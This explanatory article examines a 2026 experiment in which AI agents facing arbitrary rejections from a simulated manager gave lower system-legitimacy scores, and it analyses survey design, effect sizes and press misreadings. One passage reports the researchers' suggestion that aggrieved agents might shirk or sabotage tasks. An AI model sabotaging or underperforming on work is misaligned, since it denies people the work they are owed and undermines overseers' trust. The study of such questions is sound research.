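# Political attitude shifts measured in AI agents under harsh working conditions

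## The experiment and the survey behind the results

A simulated manager rejected some AI agents' adequate office work five or six times without explanation, and quickly accepted the work of others. The agents whose work was rejected went on to express slightly less faith in the legitimacy of the system than the others did. In one of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, these agents also expressed more support for redistribution and labor unions.

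Both results come from *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), an experiment by Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen. An agent here is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that carries out a task over several steps instead of answering a single question. Companies are giving agents more and more work that nobody watches closely. The researchers wanted to know whether the kind of work, or the treatment that comes with it, changes the political opinions agents give when asked. They put no political material into the instructions.

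### Authors, dates and form of publication

Hall is a professor of political economy at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. Late in 2025 he launched Free Systems, a lab that publishes new research weekly on the newsletter platform Substack, as he told Gilson (2026) in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. Imas is an economist at the University of Chicago, and Nguyen works at Swinburne University in Melbourne. Hall discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, Forum AI and Meta.

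According to *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the project began with Hall's social media post about MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, where a few agents had written about Marxism and received many upvotes from other agents. The usual explanation was that the models had picked up a left-leaning slant from academic writing in their training text. Nguyen thought that doing a great deal of work for none of the reward might instead lead agents to produce text closer to a Marxist view of the world. The three designed the experiment in direct messages.

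They posted the results on 26 February 2026, and Imas published a nearly identical text on his own Substack. They chose not to publish the study in a journal because, as Imas told Lichtenberg, a journal paper's models and conclusions are out of date by the time it comes out. As a result, they describe their methods in less detail than a journal would normally require.

Fortune covered the study on 7 March, and a WIRED report on 13 May made it widely known. Press accounts disagree about when the study appeared. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) calls it a "May 2026 Stanford study", while Fortune (2026), in an article of 7 May, dates it to March. All of these articles concern the same experiment from February.

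### The task and the four things that varied

Each agent learned that it was "Worker C" on a four-person text-processing team. Its job was to summarize a technical document according to a rubric, a strict list of requirements for the summary. Hall, Imas and Nguyen ran 3,680 sessions, each taking one agent from the task through the survey, on three leading models of the time: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran the experiment three independent times on Sonnet and report no such repetition for the other two models.

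In half of the sessions, the light condition, the manager accepted the summary quickly and gave clear, specific feedback. In the other half, the grinding condition, the manager sent back adequate summaries for five or six rounds, each time saying little more than that the work "still isn't fully meeting the rubric."

Three other features of the job varied. The manager was collaborative and respectful in half of the sessions, and curt and hierarchical in the rest. Half of the agents read that low-performing workers might be "shut down and replaced", and half read nothing about consequences. After the task, each agent learned how the team's pay, in credits, was split among the four workers. The split was equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin toss, or tilted toward a human-operated system. The researchers considered the coin toss the key version because merit can't justify the inequality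 it produces.

The researchers tested all 32 combinations of two kinds of work, four pay schemes, two tones and two levels of threat, with an average of 115 sessions per combination when the three models are pooled. In this factorial design, rude managers, unfair pay and threats occur in both the light and the grinding sessions. If sessions are spread evenly across the combinations, a difference between the two groups' average answers cannot come from one group having more rude managers.

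Experiments on people also need random assignment, so that resentful people are not concentrated in one group from the start. Hall, Imas and Nguyen write that they varied the four factors independently, but they do not describe a random draw. Random assignment matters less with language models, because every session of a given model starts from the same model and an empty conversation. Two identical sessions can still end in different answers, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. This is why the experiment used many sessions and compared group averages instead of single agents.

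### The survey

After the task each agent answered a survey on six subjects:

- system legitimacy, or how far the agent accepts the existing system as fair and rightful
- support for redistribution
- critique of inequality
- support for labor unions
- belief in meritocracy, the view that rewards follow ability and effort
- the obligations of companies toward AI

The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience, which are a separate kind of evidence from the survey scores.

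The agent rated each survey statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the midpoint. Each rating is an expressed attitude, meaning the answer a model gives, whether or not it reflects a belief. Because odd wording can raise or lower the rating of a single statement, researchers usually average the ratings of several statements on the same subject into an index, which is more stable.

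Agreement with some statements should lower the index score. For example, "Society needs radical restructuring" belongs to the system legitimacy index, but an agent that agrees with it is expressing less faith in the system. The standard remedy is reverse scoring, in which the researcher subtracts the answer from 8 before averaging, so that a 7 becomes a 1 and a 6 becomes a 2.

"Lower system legitimacy" and "more agreement that society needs restructuring" can describe the same answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index averages two statements and the second is reverse-scored. One agent answers 4 to "society is fair" and 5 to "society needs radical restructuring". The 5 becomes a 3, so the index is (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5. Another agent answers 4 and 6. The 6 becomes a 2, so the index is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. The second agent's agreement with the radical statement is one point higher, which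 makes its index half a point lower. The post does not give its scoring rule, but a legitimacy index that includes the restructuring statement makes sense only if that statement is reverse-scored.

A chart in the post shows the effect of grinding work on each component of the legitimacy index, and the accompanying text quotes the statement about restructuring. Blaze Media's *Researchers discover AI bots turn into Marxists* (2026) gives another statement, "society is fair", which it takes from the Telegraph. Both closely resemble statements that psychologists have long put to people. *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory*, a study of how psychological distance affects people's readiness to defend the social order, used Kay and Jost's General System Justification Scale. People answer the scale's eight statements, including "In general, you find society to be fair", from 1 to 7,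 and the answers are averaged. The study's participants averaged 4.12, close to the midpoint, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores) of 0.65. *Racial ideology, system justification, and just world belief in African Americans* used another eight-statement index, which includes "American society needs to be radically restructured" and scores it in reverse.

Hall, Imas and Nguyen probably borrowed their statements from this scale, but they name no source that would confirm it. These two statements concern society at large and don't mention the four-person team or its manager, so an agent could in principle find its manager unreasonable and still rate society as fair.

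The post does not include the full questionnaire, the session data or the code, and no public release of any of them is known. It gives the exact wording of the manager's rejection, the threat and the survey statement about restructuring, which is enough to build a similar experiment but not to recompute the reported averages. The missing wording matters most for the narrower subjects. For example, a score for "support for unions" could reflect agreement that workers should be free to join a union, which is a mild position that many people hold, or agreement with the different claim that AI agents should form one.

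### Two common misreadings

Several news reports describe working conditions that grew steadily worse until the agents turned to Marxism. Futurism's *Being a Crappy Boss to AI Chatbots* says the researchers made conditions "increasingly untenable" as the experiment went on. ThePrint describes "increasingly harsh conditions", and Mint's *Can AI agents of the world unite?* describes a simple job that the researchers then made worse.

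Conditions differed between sessions. Some agents had grinding work and others had light work, and each took the survey after its task. Hall also told Gilson that some agents got thankless tasks while others got praise and better feedback. The post reports no survey before the task, so it contains no record of any agent changing its views. Headlines about agents "becoming" skeptical refer to a difference between two groups of sessions. The threat of replacement appeared in both light and grinding sessions, and many agents in the grinding condition read nothing about being shut down.

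In the experiment, "overwork" meant five or six rejected drafts of a summary. The word can also be misread as a very long shift. Nguyen encouraged that reading when he spoke to Lichtenberg of agents asked to work "for hours and hours and hours", and Futurism wrote of monotonous tasks "without end". Five or six drafts is a small amount of writing for a language model, and Hall, Imas and Nguyen themselves call the treatment relatively weak. It was harsh because it was arbitrary. The manager rejected summaries that were good enough and never told the agent what to fix. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a week of continuous but well-managed work would affect an agent's answers.

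### A shift without any change in the model

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the large set of numbers fixed by training, and on the text it is given, called the context window. Running a session doesn't change the weights, so a model in ordinary use doesn't carry a bad day's work in memory as a person does. If the agents that took the survey after grinding work and after light work both ran on Sonnet 4.5, they were the same model with different text in the context window: the manager's messages, the agent's own drafts, and the news about pay.

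A shift in this experiment is a difference between how a model answers after one conversation and how it answers after another. It disappears when the conversation ends. Hall, Imas and Nguyen write that a new context window returns the system to baseline, meaning the answers the model gives without the harsh treatment. In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents left notes for later agents, and some of the effect carried over. The weights stayed the same there too. The later agent was responding to the earlier one's note, which was in its context window.

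## Loss of faith in the system

Hall, Imas and Nguyen say their key finding is that models gave lower system legitimacy scores after grinding work. This is the only effect they describe for models other than Sonnet 4.5. The difference was small, about 2% to 5% on the 1 to 7 scale, but for Sonnet it was fairly large relative to the usual spread of answers (a Cohen's d of -0.6).

The post gives no average scores, so we can't tell whether the agents in either group thought well or badly of the system. Lichtenberg wrote that the models "strongly endorsed" the statement "Society needs radical restructuring", but the post reports only that they endorsed it more strongly after grinding work than after light work. That would be true if the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3, and a group averaging 2.3 still disagrees with the statement.

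### What legitimacy means

Political scientists use "legitimacy" for a particular kind of support. According to *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy* (Gilley, 2006), a state is more legitimate the more its citizens treat it as rightfully holding and exercising power. Since this is a matter of degree, it makes sense to measure legitimacy on a scale.

The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as people's belief that a system has authority over them, which is part of why they obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this descriptive sense with a normative one, which concerns whether the power is really justified. A survey can measure only the descriptive sense, so the agents' lower scores are not evidence that the system deserved them.

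Unhappiness with one's own job is different from loss of faith in the system. In Gilley's example, a citizen who supports the regime because it is good at creating jobs is expressing a view about its legitimacy, while one who supports it "because I have a job" is not. Similarly, "My manager rejected my work for no reason" is a complaint about one's own treatment, while "Nobody should have the power to reject work without giving a reason" is an objection to the arrangement itself. The grinding condition gave agents plenty to complain about in their own treatment, and it takes carefully worded survey statements to tell whether they also objected to the system.

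Distrust of a manager is also different from loss of faith in the system. Voters can despise a president and still accept the presidency. The political scientist David Easton distinguished the authorities, who hold office, from the regime, which is the order's values, norms and roles. He also distinguished specific support, which depends on results, from diffuse support, which is general and durable. The lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes* list legitimacy under diffuse support. If the index measured something like diffuse support, it was a very short-lived form, since the agents' answers differed after five or six rejected drafts and returned to baseline in a new conversation.

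Loss of faith in the system is also distinct from left-wing policy views. People who want higher taxes on the rich or stronger unions often accept the state that would have to enact these policies, and some people on the right regard the state as illegitimate. The researchers measured support for redistribution and for unions with separate indices. After grinding work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro expressed less faith in the system but did not show the increase in support for redistribution and unions that Sonnet showed.

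The study's index is probably broader than Gilley's definition. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be unjust and still legitimate, because legitimacy demands less than justice does. A statement such as "society is fair" is about justice. The study's known statements resemble those in Kay and Jost's scale, which UBC Sauder's page *System Justification* describes as covering both fairness and legitimacy. An agent could score low on such an index by rating society as unfair, without denying that society's institutions have a right to govern.

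### The components of the index

Hall, Imas and Nguyen found effects "across the board" on the statements in the index, with the largest on "Society needs radical restructuring". The only other statement known to be in the index is "society is fair".

*The New State That We Are Building*, a study of political attitudes in Hungary, gives an idea of what else such an index may contain. It used five statements. Three express faith in the system: that society is fair, that policies mostly benefit the public as a whole, and that anyone has a reasonable chance of becoming rich and happy. Agreement with the other two, that Hungarian society needs radical restructuring and that society is getting worse every year, counts as less faith. It is unknown whether the agents saw all five.

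The breakdown matters because very different patterns of answers can produce the same index. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents in the light condition average 4 on each of these five statements. Reverse scoring leaves a 4 unchanged, so their index is 4. If grinding work only raises agreement with the restructuring statement to 5, the 5 counts as a 3 and the index falls to (4 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.8. The index would also be 3.8 if agreement with the three favorable statements fell to 3.8 and agreement with the two unfavorable ones rose to 4.2. In the first case the agents have reacted to a single striking phrase, while in the second they have become slightly more negative about everything.

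Every component moved, so the restructuring statement can't account for the whole result, though it may account for much of it. The text of the post doesn't include the size of each component's shift or a breakdown by model. The post describes the chart as showing the "overall" effect, which suggests that it pools all three models. If the three Sonnet runs were each as large as the apparently single runs of the other two models, Sonnet supplied three fifths of the sessions, and the pattern across statements may mostly reflect Sonnet's responses.

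The restructuring statement also doesn't specify what should change, in which direction or by what means. A socialist and a libertarian who wants to abolish most of the state could both agree with it. An agent that agrees with "radical restructuring" might want revolution, but it might also want far-reaching reform by legal means. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more precise survey question, which has models choose between changing society radically through revolutionary action, improving it gradually through reform, and defending it against subversive forces.

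The wish for large political changes is common among people. Pew Research Center's *Citizens in Advanced Economies Want Significant Changes to Their Political Systems* (2021) found that, across 17 countries and territories, a median of 56% of adults said their political system needed major changes or complete reform. That wording is milder than "radical restructuring", but the result shows that wanting far-reaching change doesn't make someone a revolutionary, or even mean that they have withdrawn their consent. Gilley counts acts of consent, such as voting and paying taxes, as part of legitimacy alongside opinions, but the agents' survey has no equivalent measure. Hall, Imas and Nguyen suggest that agents which consider the system unfair may shirk or sabotage their tasks, but they leave that question to later work.

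### Which system?

The post never defines "the system". In places it seems to mean the workplace, as when the introduction describes agents coming to doubt "the legitimacy of the system in which they operated". Myle takes it that way in *Stanford Study*, a Gadget Review article that describes the models as questioning their "digital workplace". But the statement with the largest shift in responses is about society.

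If the agents' answers were really about the workplace, the result is unsurprising, and their political views need not have changed. A manager who rejects good work five times without explaining why is running a bad process, and a lower rating would describe it fairly. The practical concern would be limited to how the agent behaves toward that manager or employer for the rest of the conversation. On this reading, however, statements about the team should have moved most, and the post mentions no such statements. The result could therefore be a survey artifact, because an agent with no way to rate its manager may have expressed its complaint through whatever statements were available, including those about society.

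Another possibility is that the answers were about the economy, and the agents generalized from one manager to how work and rewards are organized everywhere. If so, their answers on inequality, redistribution and unions should also have shifted. Sonnet's answers shifted on all three, but those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini did not. Unfair pay should also have had an effect, since it is the most obvious economic injustice in the experiment, but the researchers found no large differences between the pay schemes. The economic explanation therefore fits Sonnet only in part, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini poorly.

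The wording of the known statements best fits a third reading, that the answers were about society as a whole. This would be the strangest result, because the agents had summarized a technical document for an unreasonable manager, which gave them no evidence about courts, schools or elections. It would also have the widest consequences, because an agent whose drafts had just been rejected might then write differently about a tax proposal or a court ruling in the same conversation, though the experiment included no such task.

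People's experience of work may also shape their politics. *What is Work For?* (2026) sorts British workers by what they value in work. Those it calls "Transactional" were more in favor of dismantling existing political institutions than those it calls "Intrinsic", and modestly more likely to see the system as rigged. The two groups already differed in many ways, so comparing them can't show that bad work causes distrust of institutions. The agent experiment is better designed to test for causation, because the researchers decided which agents got the grinding work.

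More specific survey statements would help settle what the agents' answers were about. Research on people already uses them. *How Do Russians Perceive and Justify the Status Quo* describes separate scales for the general social order, the economy, relations between the sexes and politics. The distinction matters because people's views can differ from one system to another. In the Pew Research Center survey, overall demand for changes to health care was lower than for political or economic reform, but about three quarters of Americans still wanted major changes to their health care system or a complete overhaul. A follow-up with agents could use matching statements about the manager, the team, the employer, the economy and society. If the shift shrank with each step away from the manager, that would support the workplace reading. A shift of equal size at every step would suggest a general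 change of tone.

### "System skepticism" and "Marxist"

Myle attributes the quoted phrase "system skepticism" to the researchers, but it doesn't appear in their post. They write that models were more likely to "question the legitimacy of the system", under a heading that refers to "stated faith in the system". They use the word "skepticism" once, for doubts about the idea that merit justifies inequality. "System skepticism" is a reasonable short name for a low score on the legitimacy index, as long as it means no more than that. Myle uses it more broadly, describing a shift toward "questioning authority", which is not one of the survey's six subjects.

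The researchers' post uses the word "Marxist" only in its title, which is a question. Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026), an economics blog post that excerpted the study the same month, kept the question form, but many later headlines turned it into a statement. The researchers used the word more freely in interviews. Speaking to Lichtenberg, Hall mentioned "proto-Marxist rhetoric" that models pick up from the discussion site Reddit, and Nguyen mentioned "how much Marxism will be expressed" in the models' output.

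Marxism is much more specific than the belief that society needs restructuring. It holds that capitalism divides people into a class that owns businesses and machinery and a class that has to work for it, and that the interests of the two classes conflict. In *Marx on AI*, Dillow (2026) calls this division, in which capitalists have more power than workers, the essential Marxian insight. Marxists also argue that owners exploit workers by keeping part of the value workers create, and they propose collective ownership of the means of production as the remedy.

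The survey's statements on unions and inequality came closest to class conflict, and only Sonnet's answers to them shifted. That shift is not necessarily Marxist, since many people who support unions and redistribution want a capitalist economy with a stronger welfare state. The survey's six subjects did not include ownership, so the agents could not endorse the most distinctive Marxist demand. The pay scheme that gave more to a human-operated system came closest to Marx's account of exploitation, but it made little difference, which Nguyen told Lichtenberg he had not expected.

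Mint's opinion piece defends the label on other grounds. It argues that the experiment bears out Marx's theory that material conditions shape what people think, because the agents expressed different ideas when the researchers changed their conditions. Marx's theory could be right about the agents even if none of them expressed a Marxist opinion. The post suggests a similar view when it says that the agents' output looks "remarkably like class consciousness", meaning workers' awareness of their shared interests as a class.

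The best argument against this comparison is in a reader's comment under Imas's copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* The commenter accepts that the grinding condition resembles exploitative work, with its arbitrary rules and lack of recourse, but points out that material interests and economic dependency sustain class consciousness in people, while a model has no wages to lose or rent to pay. The commenter thinks the model recognized a familiar pattern, the frustrated worker under a bad manager, and continued it. The Wire likewise argues that such systems don't become Marxist in any meaningful philosophical or political sense.

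In a profile of Hall's lab published by his business school, Gilson writes that overworked agents adopt "the attitudes of disgruntled human workers". This description is milder than "Marxist" and fits the evidence better, although most disgruntled workers blame their boss, and the agents' answers shifted most on a statement about society.

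## How large the shifts were

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen call the raw shift of 2% to 5% "not large" but the standardized differences "quite meaningful". The largest of these was Sonnet 4.5's Cohen's d of -0.6. Both descriptions can be right, because Sonnet's answers varied so little from session to session that a small raw shift produced a sizable d. The usual labels for d come from research on people, and they make this shift sound bigger than it was.

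### Points on the scale

A scale from 1 to 7 spans six points, so a 2% shift is 0.12 points and a 5% shift is 0.30 points. If agents answer each statement with a whole number, shifts this small can appear only in averages. For an index that averages five statements, the mean across agents falls by 0.12 if three in five agents give one answer a step lower than they would have after light work and the rest change nothing. It falls by 0.30 if half the agents give one answer a step lower and the other half give two answers a step lower.

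It isn't clear whether the range of 2% to 5% covers the three models, the six subjects of the survey, or both. The researchers also don't say where Sonnet falls in that range.

### The same shift in standard deviations

Cohen's d divides the raw shift by the typical spread of the answers:

d = (average after grinding work − average after light work) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is usually pooled across the two groups. When the groups are equal in size, it is the square root of the average of their variances. The minus sign in -0.6 means only that scores were lower after grinding work. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, which is why Hall, Imas and Nguyen describe Sonnet's result as medium to large.

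The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much Sonnet's answers varied. A raw shift of 0.30 points, the top of the reported range, would imply a standard deviation of 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5 points, and a shift of 0.12 would imply 0.2. Even 0.5 is a narrow spread. If the distribution were bell-shaped, about two thirds of the sessions would fall within half a point of the average.

Suppose a group of people shifts by the same 0.30 points as the agents, but their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, a plausible spread for a single statement on a seven-point scale. Their d is 0.30 / 1.5 = 0.2, which counts as small.

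An index usually varies less than a single statement because averaging evens out some of the differences, so a standard deviation of 1.5 may be too large for this comparison. In the study of psychological distance mentioned earlier, people's scores on an eight-statement system justification scale had a standard deviation of 0.65. With that standard deviation, a shift of 0.30 gives a d of 0.46.

A d can also be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen grinding session scores lower than a randomly chosen light session. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, this probability is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below |d| / √2. The √2 is needed because the difference between two random scores varies more than either score alone. With no effect, the probability would be 50%.

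| Standard deviation of the answers | d for a 0.30-point shift (sign dropped) | Chance that the grinding session scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Sonnet, if its shift was 0.30) | 0.6 | 66% |
| 0.65 (people, eight-statement scale) | 0.46 | 63% |
| 1.5 (people, one statement, assumed) | 0.2 | 56% |

Even for Sonnet, the model with the largest effect size (d), about one in three grinding sessions would score higher than the light session paired with it. The shift is a tendency across many sessions, and it would be hard to tell from one agent's answers what kind of work it had done.

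### Why the spread is so narrow

Researchers noticed early that language models give less varied survey answers than people do. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT stand in for survey respondents. It reproduced average political attitudes but with less variance, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological methods for studying language models.

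Newer models' answers also vary less than people's. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the same questionnaires as those employees. On the seven-point statements, the standard deviation of the median model's answers was 0.47 times that of the employees' answers. The study didn't include the three models from the work experiment, but it did include closely related ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

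Repeated runs of one prompt are a closer comparison, because the agents in the work experiment were all "Worker C", while each simulated employee had a different profile. The agents' answers differed because of chance in how the model picks words, the different conversations that resulted, and variations in pay, tone and threat.

A model's repeated answers under a single profile vary less than the answers of different people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran each of 30 profiles 20 times on 31 models, using a statement about disliking change that was answered from 1 to 5. The answers for a single profile had an average standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.83 across the 30 real people. On a seven-point scale, 0.21 becomes about 0.3, which is within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 worked out above for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 was almost deterministic, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so a shift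 of 0.02 points would produce a d above 0.6.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar result on political and social questions. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from participants in the European Social Survey and ran them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. When they reran the same simulated respondent, its answers varied only 12% as much as answers vary among real people with the same profile.

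Training may partly explain the narrow spread. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared how people and models responded to short descriptions of people or situations, sampling 200 responses to each. Models trained to follow instructions varied less than people. Base models, which lack that training, varied more than the instruction-trained ones and often gave invalid answers. Suchecki and Florès cite earlier evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's output less diverse, but caution that this doesn't establish what caused the narrow spread in their own data.

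### What a large d means when answers barely vary

A narrow spread of scores inflates d even when it is calculated correctly. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) warns that low variability can make effect sizes "artificially large" and advises researchers to look instead at whether a pattern holds across prompts, settings and models. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin gives the example of a treatment that significantly shifts moral ratings even though all the ratings fall within 0.3 points of one another on a seven-point scale.

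Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that a standardized effect can make a small shift look large. They changed only one detail of a profile, such as the employee's gender, and divided the average change in a model's answers by how much that change varied between profiles. A model that moved every answer by the same tiny amount therefore got a large score. For Sonnet 4.6, switching gender had a standardized effect of 0.40, but the shift was only 0.10 standard deviations of people's answers. The researchers recommend reporting such shifts in human standard deviations.

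Hall, Imas and Nguyen surveyed no people, so nobody can convert the shifts in their index exactly into human standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 0.65 from the psychological distance study as a stand-in, the reported range of 0.12 to 0.30 points becomes 0.18 to 0.46 human standard deviations, usually labeled small to just under medium. This estimate relies on one sample of people and a scale that may differ from the agents' survey, but it is a fairer basis for comparing agents with people than -0.6 is.

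The -0.6 is still useful to someone who runs thousands of Sonnet agents and wants to know whether grinding work changes the agents' answers noticeably compared with how Sonnet normally varies. Sonnet's own spread is the right one to divide by for that purpose, and the change is noticeable.

### How far survey experiments move people

*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) provides a comparison with humans. In online surveys, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive information about income inequality in the United States, the link between top tax rates and economic growth, and the estate tax. About 4,000 people took part in the main experiment and another 6,000 in follow-up treatments. The information strongly affected people's views of inequality but only slightly changed their support for tax and transfer policies.

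The estate tax was the exception, with support doubling when respondents learned how few estates pay it. To compare that with a d, suppose support rose from 20% to 40% (the starting figure is invented). If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone above some threshold supports the tax, that rise requires the whole curve to shift by about 0.6 standard deviations. The shift would be 0.44 if support started at 10%, and 0.78 if it started at 30%. So among people, a d of 0.6 on a policy question would be roughly as large as the most striking result in this experiment, and far larger than its effect on most policies.

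Other experiments suggest that small effects on policy views are normal. *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution*, an OECD working paper, pools the results of 84 survey-experiment treatments from 36 studies that gave people information about inequality or their own place in the income distribution. On average, the information had a sizeable effect on people's perceptions of and concerns about inequality, but a small effect on their demand for redistribution.

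These experiments are only loosely comparable to the agent results, because they gave people facts about the economy, while the agents received no political information, only a manager's rejections. The closest human counterpart to the agents' legitimacy score is also a judgment about society, such as whether inequality is a serious problem, rather than support for a tax. Short survey experiments can move such judgments quite far, so a modest shift in system legitimacy is consistent with how people respond.

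People's opinions may also revert more slowly. Kuziemko and colleagues found that the estate tax effect was still there a month later. The agents' shift ends with the conversation unless something like a note carries it over.

When Kuziemko and colleagues prompted people in the same experiment to think negatively about the government, support for transfer programs fell substantially. Distrust therefore does not necessarily come with support for left-wing policy, since people who lose faith in the system may also lose faith in its ability to redistribute money.

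### Thousands of sessions, three models

The experiment's 3,680 sessions sampled only three models, so they tell us less about AI models in general than a survey of 3,680 people, each with a different life history, could tell us about the population they came from. Running Sonnet another thousand times would make the measurement of Sonnet more precise but would tell us little about other models.

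*From Prompts to Constructs* gives analyzing 1,000 outputs from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants as an example of a common error in the field. The resulting confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data) are too narrow for any claim about a wider population. In his workflow, Lin distinguishes the single response from the smallest unit that researchers sample or treat independently, and both from the level at which they draw conclusions. The right unit depends on the claim.

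The session is a reasonable unit for claims about Sonnet 4.5 under these particular instructions, because researchers can treat each one as a fresh draw from the range of things Sonnet might do. According to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), repeated runs likewise support conclusions about the same model with the same settings and similar prompts. The experiment tested three models, so its sample size is three for claims about language models in general. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive and not generalizing beyond the models tested.

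Even three may be an overcount, since models are not fully independent of one another either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the median model's similarity to the human sample. Models from different companies may respond alike partly because they learned from much the same text.

The wording of the experiment has the same limitation. Every grinding session used some version of the complaint that the work still wasn't meeting the rubric, so more sessions can't show whether a differently worded rejection would have the same effect. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how language models respond. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models the same questionnaires in English instead of Lithuanian, answers to individual statements moved by an average of 0.26 points, about five times the difference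 between two identical runs. That is about as large as the largest reported shift in the agents' averages after grinding work, although the movements in single answers could go in either direction and would partly cancel out in an index.

### Figures without confidence intervals

The text of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* gives no confidence interval, standard error or p-value for the 2% to 5% range or for the d of -0.6. It reports many other results without any numbers, describing Sonnet's increases on four of the other five subjects as "noticeable" and saying there were no "big differences" by pay or treatment. Without intervals, a reader can't tell whether an effect described as absent was close to zero or too uncertain to report.

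If the experiment's five runs were equal in size, Sonnet had 2,208 sessions, half in each condition. The standard error of Sonnet's main result, a d of 0.6, would then be about 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.51 to 0.69. Chance variation between sessions is a poor explanation for that effect. Lin notes that analyses that ignore clustering among responses can understate uncertainty by a factor of three or more. An interval three times as wide would still run from about 0.34 to 0.86.

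Chance can more easily produce smaller effects. Suppose one of the other models had 736 sessions, a shift of 0.12 points and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its d would be 0.24, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.4, which ranges from a negligible effect to nearly a medium one. Six subjects and three models also make 18 comparisons for the kind of work alone. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of them would look significant by chance even if grinding work had no effect. Lin recommends naming the main comparisons in advance for this reason. The post doesn't mention that the researchers did so.

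### Are the estimates conservative?

Hall, Imas and Nguyen say readers should treat these as "pretty conservative estimates" because the treatment was relatively weak. An agent had five or six drafts of one summary rejected, while a company might leave an agent on tedious or badly managed work for hours. Half of the grinding sessions also had a respectful manager, and half had no threat of replacement. The known survey statements are about society, a subject only loosely related to a dispute over a rubric. If so little bad treatment measurably shifts an agent's answers on that subject, more of it might produce a larger shift.

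A weak treatment does not make an estimate conservative. An estimate is usually called conservative when something in the method pushes it toward zero, so that the true effect of the same treatment is probably larger. A weak treatment instead gives an accurate estimate of a weak treatment's effect. Finding out how the effect grows with a stronger treatment would take a different experiment, with more than two levels of work.

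The shift may not grow much as rejections increase. If rejections work by suggesting the character of a frustrated employee, three might do so as effectively as thirty. The experiment also tested other forms of harshness, but the manager's tone made no large difference, which doesn't support a simple rule that worse treatment means a bigger shift.

The treatment may also have been stronger than it looks. Five or six rejections are a minor annoyance in a person's working life, but they made up much of an agent's conversation before the survey. Agents in the light condition were treated well rather than neutrally, so some of the gap could come from light work raising legitimacy scores. The effect of grinding work might be smaller when compared with a group that did the task and received no feedback.

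Models can exaggerate effects, too. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) lists inflated effect sizes as a concern about using models in place of people, even though GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects in large replication projects. In the Lithuanian data, for example, employees with a better attitude to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. That indirect link was 0.16 among the people and 0.42 in the median model. Models don't exaggerate every effect, however. Changing a profile from manager to non-manager moved their answers by about as much as the real difference between those groups.

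A better test would vary the number of rejections, say from none to twenty, and include a group with no feedback. If the shift kept growing with each round, the published figures would understate the effect of long stretches of bad working conditions. If it leveled off after two or three rounds, those figures would be close to the maximum for this kind of treatment.

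## Redistribution and unions: how Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini differed

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model in the experiment whose answers also shifted on subjects other than system legitimacy. After grinding work, it expressed more support for redistribution and labor unions, more criticism of inequality, and more agreement that AI companies are obliged to treat their models fairly. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen call these increases "noticeable" and write that they do not appear for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

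| Survey subject | Claude Sonnet 4.5 after grinding work | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro after grinding work |
|---|---|---|
| System legitimacy | Lower (d of -0.6) | Lower, with a smaller d |
| Support for redistribution | Noticeably higher | No such difference |
| Critique of inequality | Noticeably higher | No such difference |
| Support for labor unions | Noticeably higher | No such difference |
| Obligations of AI companies to their models | Noticeably higher | No such difference |
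| Belief in meritocracy | No separate result in the text | No separate result in the text |

Nguyen kept to this limit when he told Lichtenberg that the effects concerned "some of these models." Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* also restricts them to Claude, but describes it as the only agent to "start stating support" for redistribution and unions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini gave more progressive answers than Sonnet to begin with, but that wording suggests that they didn't support either. Sonnet may still have been the least progressive of the three after grinding work if its increases were within the reported range of 0.12 to 0.30 points.

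### What agreement commits an agent to

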